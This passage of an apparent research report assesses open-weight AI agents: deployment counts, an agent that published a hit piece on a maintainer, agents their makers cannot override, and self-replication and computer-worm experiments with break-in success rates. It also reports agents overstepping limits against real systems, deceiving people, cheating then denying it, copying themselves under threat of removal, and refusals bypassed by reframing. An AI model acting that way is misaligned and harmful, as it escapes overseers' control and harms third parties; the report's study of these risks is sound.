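| OpenClaw | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | 2026 | 17,470 |
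| OpenClaw | *ASTELD* | Late March 2026 | About 500,000 |

The highest OpenClaw figure is nearly 30 times the lowest. Real growth probably explains part of the difference, and different counting methods explain some of the rest. For instance, Censys searched for web pages with two particular titles, and a team that identifies the program differently will get a different total. An assessor can conclude that tens of thousands of people put an agent on the public internet within weeks of hearing about it, but shouldn't rely on any one number.

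These counts are also not limited to open-weight agents, because OpenClaw works with closed models too. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user who tried several models says the harness was developed around Anthropic's Claude and works best with it. The same user spent more than $400 on Claude in one week. That price will tempt many operators to try a model they can run at home.

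### Why scans miss private copies

A scan finds machines that accept connections from strangers, but an agent doesn't need to accept any. It can read web pages, send email and publish code over outgoing connections, which a home router normally allows even while it blocks unexpected incoming ones. An open port therefore shows how easily outsiders can get in, but not much about what the agent can do or whether anyone reads its logs.

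These counts would probably miss all three operators who downloaded Qwen3.6-27B. The hospital's server has no internet connection, the hobbyist's PC sits behind a home router, and the attacker has good reason to keep strangers out. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not find servers behind firewalls, shared home connections or password-protected gateways, or any that used IPv6 or an unusual port. They also looked only for Ollama and warn against applying their results to other programs such as vLLM.

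The restriction to one port could exclude many copies, since only 47% of those in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* used OpenClaw's standard port. In the same data, 98.6% of the copies were on cloud or hosting networks, although OpenClaw's designers meant it to run on personal devices. This is most likely because most home installations are invisible from outside. Censys adds that many operators reportedly reach their agents through encrypted tunnels, and that nobody has published a figure for how many do.

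Download counts include private copies but give even less information about how people use them. A company's automated systems may download the same file every day, and one download can supply a thousand machines. Hugging Face's figures also exclude downloads from Ollama's own model library.

Even so, downloads suggest that private copies outnumber visible ones. If only 1% (an invented figure) of gpt-oss-120b's three million monthly downloads led to a lasting installation, one month would add 30,000 copies of that model alone. That is nearly twice the total number of Ollama servers that Xu and colleagues found on the last day of their count.

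Counts of altered models have a similar limitation. Casper's search found roughly 7,000, but that doesn't show how many people run them, because a few may be very popular and thousands may have no users. Casper and colleagues also point out that open models are often modified and redistributed many times, in several countries, so a count under the original name can miss many of the copies.

### What users say about supervision

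According to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), OpenClaw's security guidance recommends reserving the riskiest tools, such as those that run commands or control a browser, for trusted agents. There seems to be no representative survey of how many users follow that advice.

The closest evidence is *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit posts and comments about OpenClaw from 31 January to 26 April 2026. The study used a language model to pick out first-person accounts and label what each writer cared about, which part of the agent it concerned, and whether the writer got what they wanted. Human coders checked samples of the labels. The final set contained 73,093 posts.

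People's concerns centered on conditions they had set before the agent started work: what it could reach, what it cost, what it recorded and when it had to ask. Those who wrote about what the agent delivered were usually satisfied, but those who wrote about supervising it mostly were not, whichever kind of value was at stake. They were least satisfied with tracking what the agent used up, where only 35% of posts described the writer's wishes as met.

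These results suggest that supervising an agent is hard for people who try, but can't show how many people try. Someone who never opens the logs has little to write about supervision, so the least attentive users are probably missing from posts about it. Reddit users are also unlikely to be typical of companies running agents, and the labels don't show how many people switched approvals to automatic.

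### An agent with an unknown operator

A case from February 2026 shows what a lightly supervised deployment can look like. A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. As Willison (2026) recounts, volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the proposal, which was clearly AI-generated. The agent behind the account responded with a blog post attacking him for prejudice.

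Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new code contributions, and Shambaugh had set this task aside to help beginners learn. The operator was still unknown when he wrote *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, and he says he had no way to trace who was behind the agent. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

The operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent, called MJ Rathbun, was a copy of OpenClaw. It had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the operator's files. The operator had told it to find projects, write and submit code, and check for replies on a schedule.

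The operator says they gave the agent very little day-to-day guidance, and neither asked for the blog post nor read it before the agent published it. They then left the agent running for six more days and did not explain why. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and the GitHub account is no longer active.

Isolating the agent was sensible, but it protected only the operator. The agent still had an internet connection and permission to publish, which was all it needed to harm Shambaugh. A survey of sandbox use would have counted this operator as careful.

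The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Neither Shambaugh nor The Decoder identifies the models, so it is unknown whether any of them had open weights. The case still shows how an operator using closed models can escape most of a provider's monitoring without downloading anything. Each provider could see and refuse its own share of the requests, but none could recognise a pattern across the whole week.

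### Agents that their makers could not override

Some developers have deliberately given up control of an agent. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes TEE_HEE, an agent with its own account on the social network X. Its developers wanted to prove that no person was writing the posts, so they ran the agent in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides a program's data even from the machine's owner.

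The developers gave the program an email account and an X account. Inside the protected environment, it generated new passwords for both, removed any linked phone number and logged out every other session, so the developers could no longer log in. Outsiders could confirm that the published code was running by checking a certificate signed by the hardware.

TEE_HEE's makers kept some control over it. The program was designed to reveal the passwords to them after seven days, and they could cut the power to its one machine at any time. The language model ran elsewhere. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes them on to other companies' models, and OpenRouter could also have stopped answering. Nous Research doesn't name the model.

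*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studied Spore.fun, an experiment that developers at the Phala Network launched publicly in December 2024. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on X, and used the proceeds to rent protected servers from Phala. If the token's market value reached $500,000, the software created "offspring" with slightly changed settings. An agent whose token did not reach that value in time, for example within 14 days, deleted itself.

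The original agent had 13 descendants over four further generations. By May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. Automated traders were a major cause of the descendants' failure, because they bought up new tokens the moment they appeared and left little for ordinary buyers.

People chose each agent's starting tools and the rules for reproduction, and traders decided which agents could pay their bills. Phala, which sells the server time, nevertheless advertises this as evolution "without human intervention". Hu and Rong describe a hastily written patch that changed how the second generation launched its tokens, so developers could apparently also alter the design between generations. But under the experiment's rules, nobody could directly change what a running agent did.

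Many people were watching, however. The agents posted in public, and their payments were on a public ledger. Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts from the original agent alone, covering January to April 2025. Spore.fun's audience read everything but couldn't stop the agents, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator could have stopped the agent but wasn't reading its work. An assessor who rates oversight on a single scale from "monitored" to "unmonitored" would miss this difference between watching an agent and being able to stop it.

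It isn't certain that Spore.fun used open weights either. Hu and Rong say the language model ran on Phala's protected servers. If so, its weights were probably open, since the developer of a closed model would be unlikely to load it onto hardware rented by strangers. But TEE_HEE's protected program used an outside service for its model, and Spore.fun's agents could have done the same.

Open weights make this kind of agent easier to keep running. A closed developer can refuse to serve an agent with no identifiable owner, but any hosting company can offer an open model on its own terms. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents that outlive their owners, notes that Venice.ai already sells access to open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. Such agents still appear to be uncommon. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which considers self-supporting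 agents a near-term possibility, says that today's agents typically depend on a human operator for computing power and tools.

### How much anyone knows

Researchers can count the copies that respond to anyone on the internet, but they can't say what share of all copies these are, because nobody knows the total. The share that runs with broad permissions and no supervision is even less certain, because an internet scan can't show an operator's approval settings or whether anyone reads the logs.

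The documented cases don't fill this gap. Closed models carried out the July 2026 break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody has established that MJ Rathbun, TEE_HEE or the Spore.fun agents ran on open weights. Perhaps harmful agents built on open weights are rare, or perhaps victims can't tell which model they were dealing with, just as Shambaugh couldn't.

A random survey of operators would show how common some of these practices are. If 100 out of 1,000 said they used automatic approval and never read the logs, the true share would probably lie between 8% and 12%. Rare deployments are much harder to measure. If none of the 1,000 had let an agent with money and accounts run unwatched for months, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 operators in every million. Attackers would also be unlikely to respond.

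Companies that make harnesses could provide better figures on ordinary users by publishing how many turn on automatic approval and how long their agents then run without human intervention. They would need to collect this data from users' private machines, and some people choose open-weight models to avoid such data collection.

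## What a model can do with the position it is given

An AI system may be able to improve the starting position its operator gives it. If an agent on a hobbyist's PC sets up a copy of itself on a second machine, switching off the PC won't stop the copy. An assessor who caps an agent's starting resources needs to know how easily it could get more. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this by telling models to copy themselves.

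RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources such as a server, getting the model's weights out, starting a copy, and keeping it running for a long time. The five leading models they tested managed many of the tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat. The researchers scored the tasks separately, so the results couldn't show whether a model could do everything in one run.

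Publishing the weights almost eliminates the second part, since nobody guards them. In tests by Air and colleagues, some agents worked out without any hint that the new machine could simply download the weights from Hugging Face. Leaving aside how long a copy survives, the chance that one attempt succeeds is then roughly:

chance of finding a suitable machine × chance of getting into it × chance of starting a copy there

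Researchers have usually supplied at least one of these, which sets that factor to 1 or close to it.

### Starting a copy

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested only the last factor. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave each AI system access to a target machine and told it to replicate, without explaining how. The system had to move the files, install missing software, and start both the model and its harness. The researchers counted a trial as a success if the copy answered requests and could keep running without the original.

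Of 32 models given ten trials each, 11 succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. These rates are imprecise, because one success in ten trials is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 40%. The task was close to routine system administration, since the "machines" were isolated environments on one physical server. The team made some targets harder, with missing tools, a restricted network or too little disk space, and still saw some successes.

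Real machines vary much more. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), both of Anthropic, tested a model with only 9 billion parameters on nine types of hardware, and it got a language model running on eight. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on their work, the machines included a small hobbyist board, a Mac and a gaming PC, and the model was installing an older one with 8 billion parameters.

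Small models also got better at this step when they left notes for later copies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that success rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A copy that inherits such notes starts from a better position than its predecessor, even with the same weights and hardware.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine, around an open-weight model that runs on one data-centre card. Their agent kept making syntax errors when it tried to install itself, so the researchers did much of that work themselves by writing tools to package its software, install what it needed and launch the new copy. With these tools, the agent installed itself on 88% of the machines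 it had broken into. An operator without similar tools should expect a lower rate.

### Getting in

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined the break-in with the copying. They gave an agent the address of a server running a deliberately weak website. The agent had to find the weakness, collect login details, take control of the server, and start a second agent to install the copy. The harness approved every command automatically, and the target already had suitable graphics cards. The table gives the results for the first target, and its last two columns leave out runs in which the model refused.

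| Model | Hardware | Refused | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 card | 11 of 59 | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | One A100 card | 0 of 31 | 25 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | One A100 card | 1 of 26 | 9 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100 cards | 77 of 124 | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 (19%) |

Qwen3.6-27B did better than Qwen3.5-122B, a model more than four times its size, mostly because its handover between the two agents succeeded more often. Qwen3.5-122B took control of 30 servers but started the second agent on only 15 of them, while Qwen3.6-27B started it on 27 of 28. The two models also used different harnesses. Air and colleagues did not tune either harness, so a better one might well close the gap.

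If refusals count as failures, Qwen3.6-27B's success rate drops to 27% and Qwen3.5-122B's to 7%. These lower rates are the better estimates for an operator who uses the model as released, while the higher ones fit an operator who has removed its refusals. Even unaltered models refused inconsistently. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time against the first target, never against the second and 78% of the time against the third. The researchers could often get past a refusal by describing the task as a competition or a safety test.

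The researchers also ran closed models, which installed Qwen3.5-122B on the target because they had no access to their own weights. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs that it didn't refuse. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36. If open models trail closed ones by three to seven months, models that match Opus 4.6 at this task may have been available to download by September 2026. This is a rough guess, since the lag varies between skills.

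All these models attacked poorly defended servers. Each had one easily exploited weakness, no firewall or intrusion detection, and login details stored where a successful intruder would find them. Air and colleagues acknowledge that real websites rarely expose login details this way, so an attacker would usually need further steps to take over the machine.

Guan and colleagues used a wider range of targets, 33 simulated machines running various versions of Linux and Windows. Their agent gained administrator rights in 44% of its attempts. In most failures it had chosen a sensible approach but made mistakes in the code. The researchers also added three machines with flaws that became public after the model's training ended. The agent took over these machines in 41 of 67 attempts, using public descriptions of the flaws. So an old copy of a model can still do harm after its knowledge goes out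 of date if it can read recent security notices.

Newer open models can attack harder targets, though not reliably. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

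Some systems outside the laboratory are also weak. The Claude models that broke into three organisations during Anthropic's tests started with more access than anyone intended. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner had left the test environments connected. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. A hobbyist could also leave a test environment connected to the internet by mistake.

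### From one copy to many

A model that copies itself is much harder to remove if its copies can make further copies. Air and colleagues tested this by setting a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B against a second server with a different weakness, then repeating the process with a third. Excluding runs in which the model refused, it succeeded in 10 of 114 runs at the second stage and 6 of 94 at the third. With only one attempt at each stage, the whole chain would succeed about once in 900 tries.

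But an agent that nobody stops can try again. At the third stage's success rate of about 6%, 11 attempts would give it about even odds of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. The researchers put a successful replication at 30 to 60 minutes, so 11 attempts might take less than a day.

They also ran one chain on ordinary rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine with a single prompt. It broke into the second, installed its weights and harness, and passed on the prompt, and the new copy did the same to the next. The chain reached the fourth machine in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. But the researchers had set up each machine so that the target's name in the prompt pointed to the next machine, so no copy had to search for a target. Because this was a single chain, it also doesn't show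 how often such attempts succeed.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, calling the system "more a worm with a planner attached". This is a fair description, and it suggests using a measure from epidemiology. The number of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one other, on average, before somebody stops it. To do that, a copy would have to attack more than three suitable machines at a 33% success rate, or about 16 at 6%. A model with a poor success rate can therefore still spread if weak targets are plentiful and nobody interferes, while one with a high success rate will die out if targets are rare.

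Guan and colleagues gave every machine on their network at least one weakness, so their worm had plenty of targets. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each time. On average it copied itself to 20.4 of the 33 machines, and the longest chain of copies was seven generations long. When one copy failed against a difficult machine, others tried different approaches, and copies shared the passwords they found.

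Most of these copies did not include a model. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having graphics cards, and copies on the others sent their requests to a model running elsewhere. In the week-long runs, even copies on the five machines used a pool of cards supplied by the researchers. In a separate test by Guan and colleagues, the agent set up the model on a machine with its own card in 22 of 32 attempts. Zhou and Freeman cite the study as evidence that agents can copy weights across a cluster of machines. The separate test supports that, but the spread to 20.4 machines is evidence about the worm's other software.

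### Which machines can hold a copy

Air and colleagues estimate that renting one A100 card, which is enough to run Qwen3.6-27B, costs $1 to $2 an hour, and that renting two H100 cards for Qwen3.5-122B costs $5 to $8. Running a copy for 30 days would therefore cost $720 to $1,440 for the smaller model and $3,600 to $5,760 for the larger one. A copy on a stolen server costs its operator nothing, but few servers have suitable cards. Air and colleagues didn't test how hard it is to find suitable servers that are also reachable and vulnerable, but they think this is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

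Copying a model to another machine also requires transferring its weights. Qwen3.5-122B's weights take up about 119 gigabytes. Transferring them would take 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, a plausible speed between data centres, or about 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. If the target machine has a faster connection, it can avoid the slow upload by downloading the weights from a public source.

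Zhou and Freeman tested whether a copy could run without data-centre hardware. They bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each, with 4 gigabytes of memory apiece, and divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across them by hand. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, it takes 43 minutes to produce 1,000 tokens, which is less than two pages of text.

Even a large number of such devices would have little computing power. The Chinese report mentions Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, many of them TV boxes. The researchers calculated that a network of that size could run about 133,000 copies at once, with the combined output of about 40 H100 cards. At Air and colleagues' prices, anyone could rent that much computing power for $100 to $160 an hour. A model that moved onto TV boxes would mainly gain a position that no single owner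 or hosting company could take away.

In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices. An agent running GLM-5.2 had to find the other machines, copy its software to them and get a model running on each. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. The smaller open models in the test completed individual steps but failed to carry them out in sequence.

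Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the test software launched the agents, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed", he wrote. His point about instructions is a weak objection to a test of capability, since a model has to try before anyone can see whether it can succeed. The missing login is a more serious limitation, because the test can't show how often the agents would have got in if one had been required.

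The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises another objection, that the controlling model ran elsewhere. GLM-5.2 did the work, but it installed a model with 8 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 shares its base model with GLM-5.3, which has about 743 billion parameters, so even at 8 bits its weights would fill the memory of about 186 TV boxes. Models small enough to fit on the devices could not yet spread on their own.

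Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close soon. They write that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, models of 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026, and small models that carry their own weights from device to device may be possible soon after. They expect such a system to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling every few days. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become a million in 60 days, assuming it kept finding vulnerable devices and nobody removed any copies.

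Air and colleagues' results seem to contradict the claim that small models can't yet do the whole job, since Qwen3.6-27B did it in a third of its runs. Different set-ups probably explain this. Air and colleagues targeted a conventional server with a powerful card, where widely used software runs a model with little adjustment, and their harness split the work between two agents. Zhou and Freeman's agents had to cope with unusual devices. A limit such as "30 billion parameters is too small" therefore holds only for a particular kind of target.

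Air and colleagues also provide some independent evidence that small models are improving fast. Qwen3.5-35B took full control of the server in 9 of 25 runs, while its successor of the same size did so in 25 of 31. The rise in complete copies, from none to four, is less convincing, because if the four successes were distributed at random among the runs, all of them would fall to the newer model about 9% of the time. If a small model matches GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of the year, it will have done so on unlocked machines, and to spread through real homes it would still have to break into the computers there.

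### What the researchers supplied

The table sets out what each group gave its models. A dash means that there is no figure to compare.

| | Pan and colleagues | Air and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Zhou and Freeman, eight-machine test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Isolated environments on one server | One A100 or two H100s, with similar cards on the target | 33 simulated machines and a shared pool of data-centre cards | Eight cloud computers imitating Android devices |
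| Permissions | Command line, no human approval | Command line, every command approved in advance | Full autonomy inside a sealed network | Free to copy itself to the other machines |
| Target difficulty | Access already given | One easy weakness, no defences | At least one weakness per machine, no defences | No login required |
| Human help | A general-purpose harness | The target's address and an outline of the steps | Tools for installing copies and guidance on attacks | Software that launched the agents, and an instruction to spread |
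| Refusals | – | 0% to 62% on the first target, depending on the model | – | – |
| Success | 11 of 32 models, at least once in ten trials | 16 of 48 runs for Qwen3.6-27B, 9 of 47 for Qwen3.5-122B | 20.4 of 33 machines in a week, on average | All eight machines in 4 of 5 trials |

These success rates are upper bounds for a copy that has to find its own targets on the internet, because every kind of help in the table raises at least one factor in the calculation. Giving the model a target's address removes the search, which could matter more than everything else if suitable servers are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that one reachable server in 200 has a good enough card, and one in 50 of those is as weak as Air and colleagues' target. Only one server in 10,000 would then be suitable, and at a 33% success rate, Qwen3.6-27B would have to go through about 30,000 servers for each new copy.

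Missing defences make a break-in more likely and let an agent repeat a failed attack any number of times. On a monitored network, the tenth attempt might get the agent removed. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would help their worm hide, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rates their study as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly.

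An agent can copy itself more easily when it has ready-made tools and suitable hardware. An agent that has to write its own installation tools will fail more often, and one that breaks into an ordinary web server will usually find no GPU that can run its model. It might still install the rest of its software there and send requests to a model running elsewhere, as most copies of Guan and colleagues' worm did. A copy like this depends on the machines that run the model.

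The agents in these tests also had generous permissions, but many operators grant the same ones. If a person had been approving each command, the agent would have had to persuade that person to approve a break-in. When commands are approved automatically, the remaining limits have to come from the computer, and an agent may interfere with those too. On several occasions, Guan and colleagues' agent rewrote its own code after failing, sometimes to get around security controls on the machine it was using. The researchers had expected that the agent might control anything inside the machine, so they enforced containment from outside it.

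An operator who wants the model to spread could exceed these rates. The Qwen models in Air and colleagues' tests had no extra training for the task, and neither did Guan and colleagues' model. A determined attacker could fine-tune a newer model, write better tools and supply a list of vulnerable servers. Most of the help in the table is therefore realistic for the attacker's copy of Qwen3.6-27B. The hobbyist's copy would have automatic approvals and an internet connection but no server list, no special tools and no instruction to replicate.

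### Renting a server instead

The hobbyist's agent has a browser logged in to a shopping site, probably with a saved payment card. An agent that can pay for a server doesn't need to break into one, but none of the four groups gave their models money. At $1 to $2 an hour, $100 would keep a copy of Qwen3.6-27B running on a rented A100 for 50 to 100 hours. The agent could choose a machine with the right GPU and a fast connection, and the hosting company would give it full control, so it could skip the hardest parts of Air and colleagues' test.

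The agent would still have to open an account and pass any identity or payment checks. Spore.fun's agents paid for their own servers, but they used software that people had written for that purpose, and the company providing the servers welcomed them. A general-purpose agent might be stopped by a confirmation code sent to the hobbyist's phone, or it might get through easily because the browser is already logged in to a cloud account.

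A rented copy is also easier to shut down than one on a stolen server, because the hobbyist can cancel the card and the hosting company can close the account. To keep running, the copy would need another source of money before the first ran out. An assessor who tests only an agent's hacking skill could therefore underestimate how far it would get with a payment card and overestimate how far it would get without one.

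## Whether the goal comes from the operator or the model

In most replication tests, researchers told the model to copy itself, so the results can't show whether it would do so when an operator had asked for something else. With open weights this is hard to predict, because the operator chooses the agent's tools and permissions, writes its instructions, and can retrain it until its tendencies differ from those the developer tested.

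One way to tell an AI actor from a person's weapon is to imagine someone who wants no harm running the same copy with the same tools. The system was an actor if the harm would continue, and a weapon if it would stop, however many steps the system took unaided. By this test, the attacker's copy of Qwen3.6-27B is a weapon. The hobbyist's copy is an actor if it does damage, because the hobbyist only wanted errands done.

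The table separates four ways in which the harm can start. They call for different tests, and they leave the developer with different duties.

| Where the harm starts | Example | What the assessor should assume | The developer's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator orders it | An attacker tells an agent to break into company networks | Full effort at the harmful task, with refusals removed | Test what the weights can do after hostile retraining |
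| The operator sets an ordinary goal, and the agent pursues it harmfully | An agent told to keep a website running takes over other people's servers | Everyday instructions, broad permissions, nobody checking | Train and test the model to stay within limits; publish safe default settings |
| Fine-tuning creates a harmful tendency | A firm retrains a model on flawed examples, and it starts deceiving customers | Tendencies that differ from those of the tested model | Test how easily fine-tuning corrupts the model; explain how to avoid it |
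| The released weights already have the tendency | A model hides its mistakes from whoever checks its work | The same tendency in every unmodified copy, including the hospital's | Find it before release; warn operators if it comes to light later |

### Orders from the operator or a stranger

When the operator orders the harm, the model's own tendencies hardly matter, because the operator can remove its refusals. An assessor can usually treat such a case as human misuse. The exception is a system that its operator can no longer stop. Suppose an attacker tells a worm to spread, and the police arrest him a week later. The copies keep carrying out his order, and he can't withdraw it. This outcome fits the definition of loss of control even though a person set the goal, so an assessor who classifies every ordered attack as misuse will miss such cases.

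Orders can also come from someone other than the operator. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers interacted with a group of agents for two weeks. Some of the agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, and ran destructive commands. The hobbyist's agent reads incoming email all night, so a stranger who knew what to write might use it to cause harm without the hobbyist noticing.

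### Ordinary goals, harmful methods

An operator who gives an agent a task usually names the result and leaves the method open. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a cyber security challenge, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. It ran the challenge 122 times across several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, or about 8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the models involved, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

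AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what the agents had done, but a hobbyist has no security team to detect or contain such an incident.

*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) recounts that the agents in the AISI incident also invented human identities to deceive people. Moody describes another case in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board while they worked on tasks, and posed as one of its administrators. He still calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the important issues. He is right that the word suggests a rebellion for which there is no evidence here. But an assessor can sort these cases without supposing that a model wants anything, by asking which result the system was working towards and who chose it.

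Similar behaviour is common in AISI's other cyber tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the institute tested sometimes tried to cheat, which AISI defines as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Nobody had told the models to break the rules, and they often did not admit it when testers questioned them afterwards. The rates are probably lower for tasks like shopping or bookkeeping, because a hacking test already asks the model to break into things.

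### Copying without an order to copy

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether agents would copy themselves unprompted during everyday work of this kind. The researchers, at Shanghai AI Laboratory, ran each agent as an online service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines whose software starts and stops copies of programs. They told the agent to keep its request queue and response time healthy and to take "appropriate measures" if either got worse. The prompt didn't mention copying, but the agent could issue commands to the cluster, including one that sets how many copies of a service run. The researchers then simulated a surge in demand and recorded how often the agent exceeded three copies, the number they considered enough.

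In a second scenario, an automated process kept removing the agent's running copies to free up resources. The researchers prompted the agent to keep the service available and intended it to do so by setting up a separate installation that the process would leave alone.

They tested 21 models ten times in each scenario, counting three models twice, once with explicit reasoning and once without. The table shows some of the results.

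| Model | Weights | Trials with too many copies, surge in demand | Trials with too many copies, threat of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Open | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 10% | 80% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Open | 30% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Open | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 30% | 80% |
| o4-mini | Closed | 60% | 30% |

With only ten trials, a score of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. But some differences are too large to be chance. When the scenario changed, Claude Sonnet 4 went from none of ten trials to nine, while Qwen-2.5-72B went from all ten to none. An assessor who ran only one of the two scenarios would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was more cautious.

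Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that more than half the models have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication is too strong. In the surge scenario, 14 of the 21 made too many copies at least once, but only seven did so in half their trials or more. Starting more copies is also the normal remedy for an overloaded service. The prompt didn't say that three would be enough, and every copy stayed on the operator's own cluster, where the operator could remove it. In an earlier version of this test, run by the same laboratory, a person told the agent to keep the service healthy, and copying was an obvious way to do that. The July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which reports that earlier test, nevertheless attributes the copying to "autonomous intent", as opposed to an external command.

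In a more worrying variation on the surge test, Zhang and colleagues told four models that they were not permitted to consume or interfere with any cluster resources. o4-mini copied itself in two of ten trials, down from nine in the original test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped altogether. Qwen3-32B, with explicit reasoning off, still copied itself in nine. The paper's results show that Claude Sonnet 4 did so in all ten, although the discussion section describes the Claude models as complying. Some agents may have ignored the instruction because it left them no obvious way to finish the job, but operators often write contradictory instructions.

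The researchers then added that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. o4-mini's copying rose from two trials in ten to three. They interpreted this as a sign that self-preservation can override constraints, but one extra trial can't support that conclusion.

By contrast, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found no evidence yet of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. The institute defines self-replication as copying without an explicit prompt to do so, which would technically include what Zhang's agents did. But AISI is concerned with models that spread across the internet, which is very different from adding copies inside the owner's cluster. The two findings are compatible if agents copy themselves when a task gives them a reason to and have not been observed doing so without one.

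AISI's finding is less conclusive than it sounds. The report describes a search of more than 2,700 test transcripts for signs that models were underperforming on purpose, but no similar search for replication attempts. The report also predates every model released in 2026. Success rates in replication tests don't help either, since AISI warns that even a perfect score on the tests by Black and colleagues wouldn't mean a model would try to replicate unprompted.

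### Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Operators can also give a model a harmful tendency without meaning to. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. An operator who retrains a model for one job may test only whether it does that job and miss such a change.

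Many open models do not show this effect. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 of them on insecure code, twice each. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned both times, and three others did once. The researchers also had the models complete neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. In the completion from a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code, the speaker ended the friendship, while in the one from the version trained on insecure code, the speaker went after the person with a gun.

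Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment usually appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and showed no misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of the new skill. A developer can release the weights with advice to stop early, but an operator who isn't looking for misalignment won't know when to stop.

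Other training data can do more damage. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. Their score is the rise in the rate of bad behaviour as a share of the largest possible rise:

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

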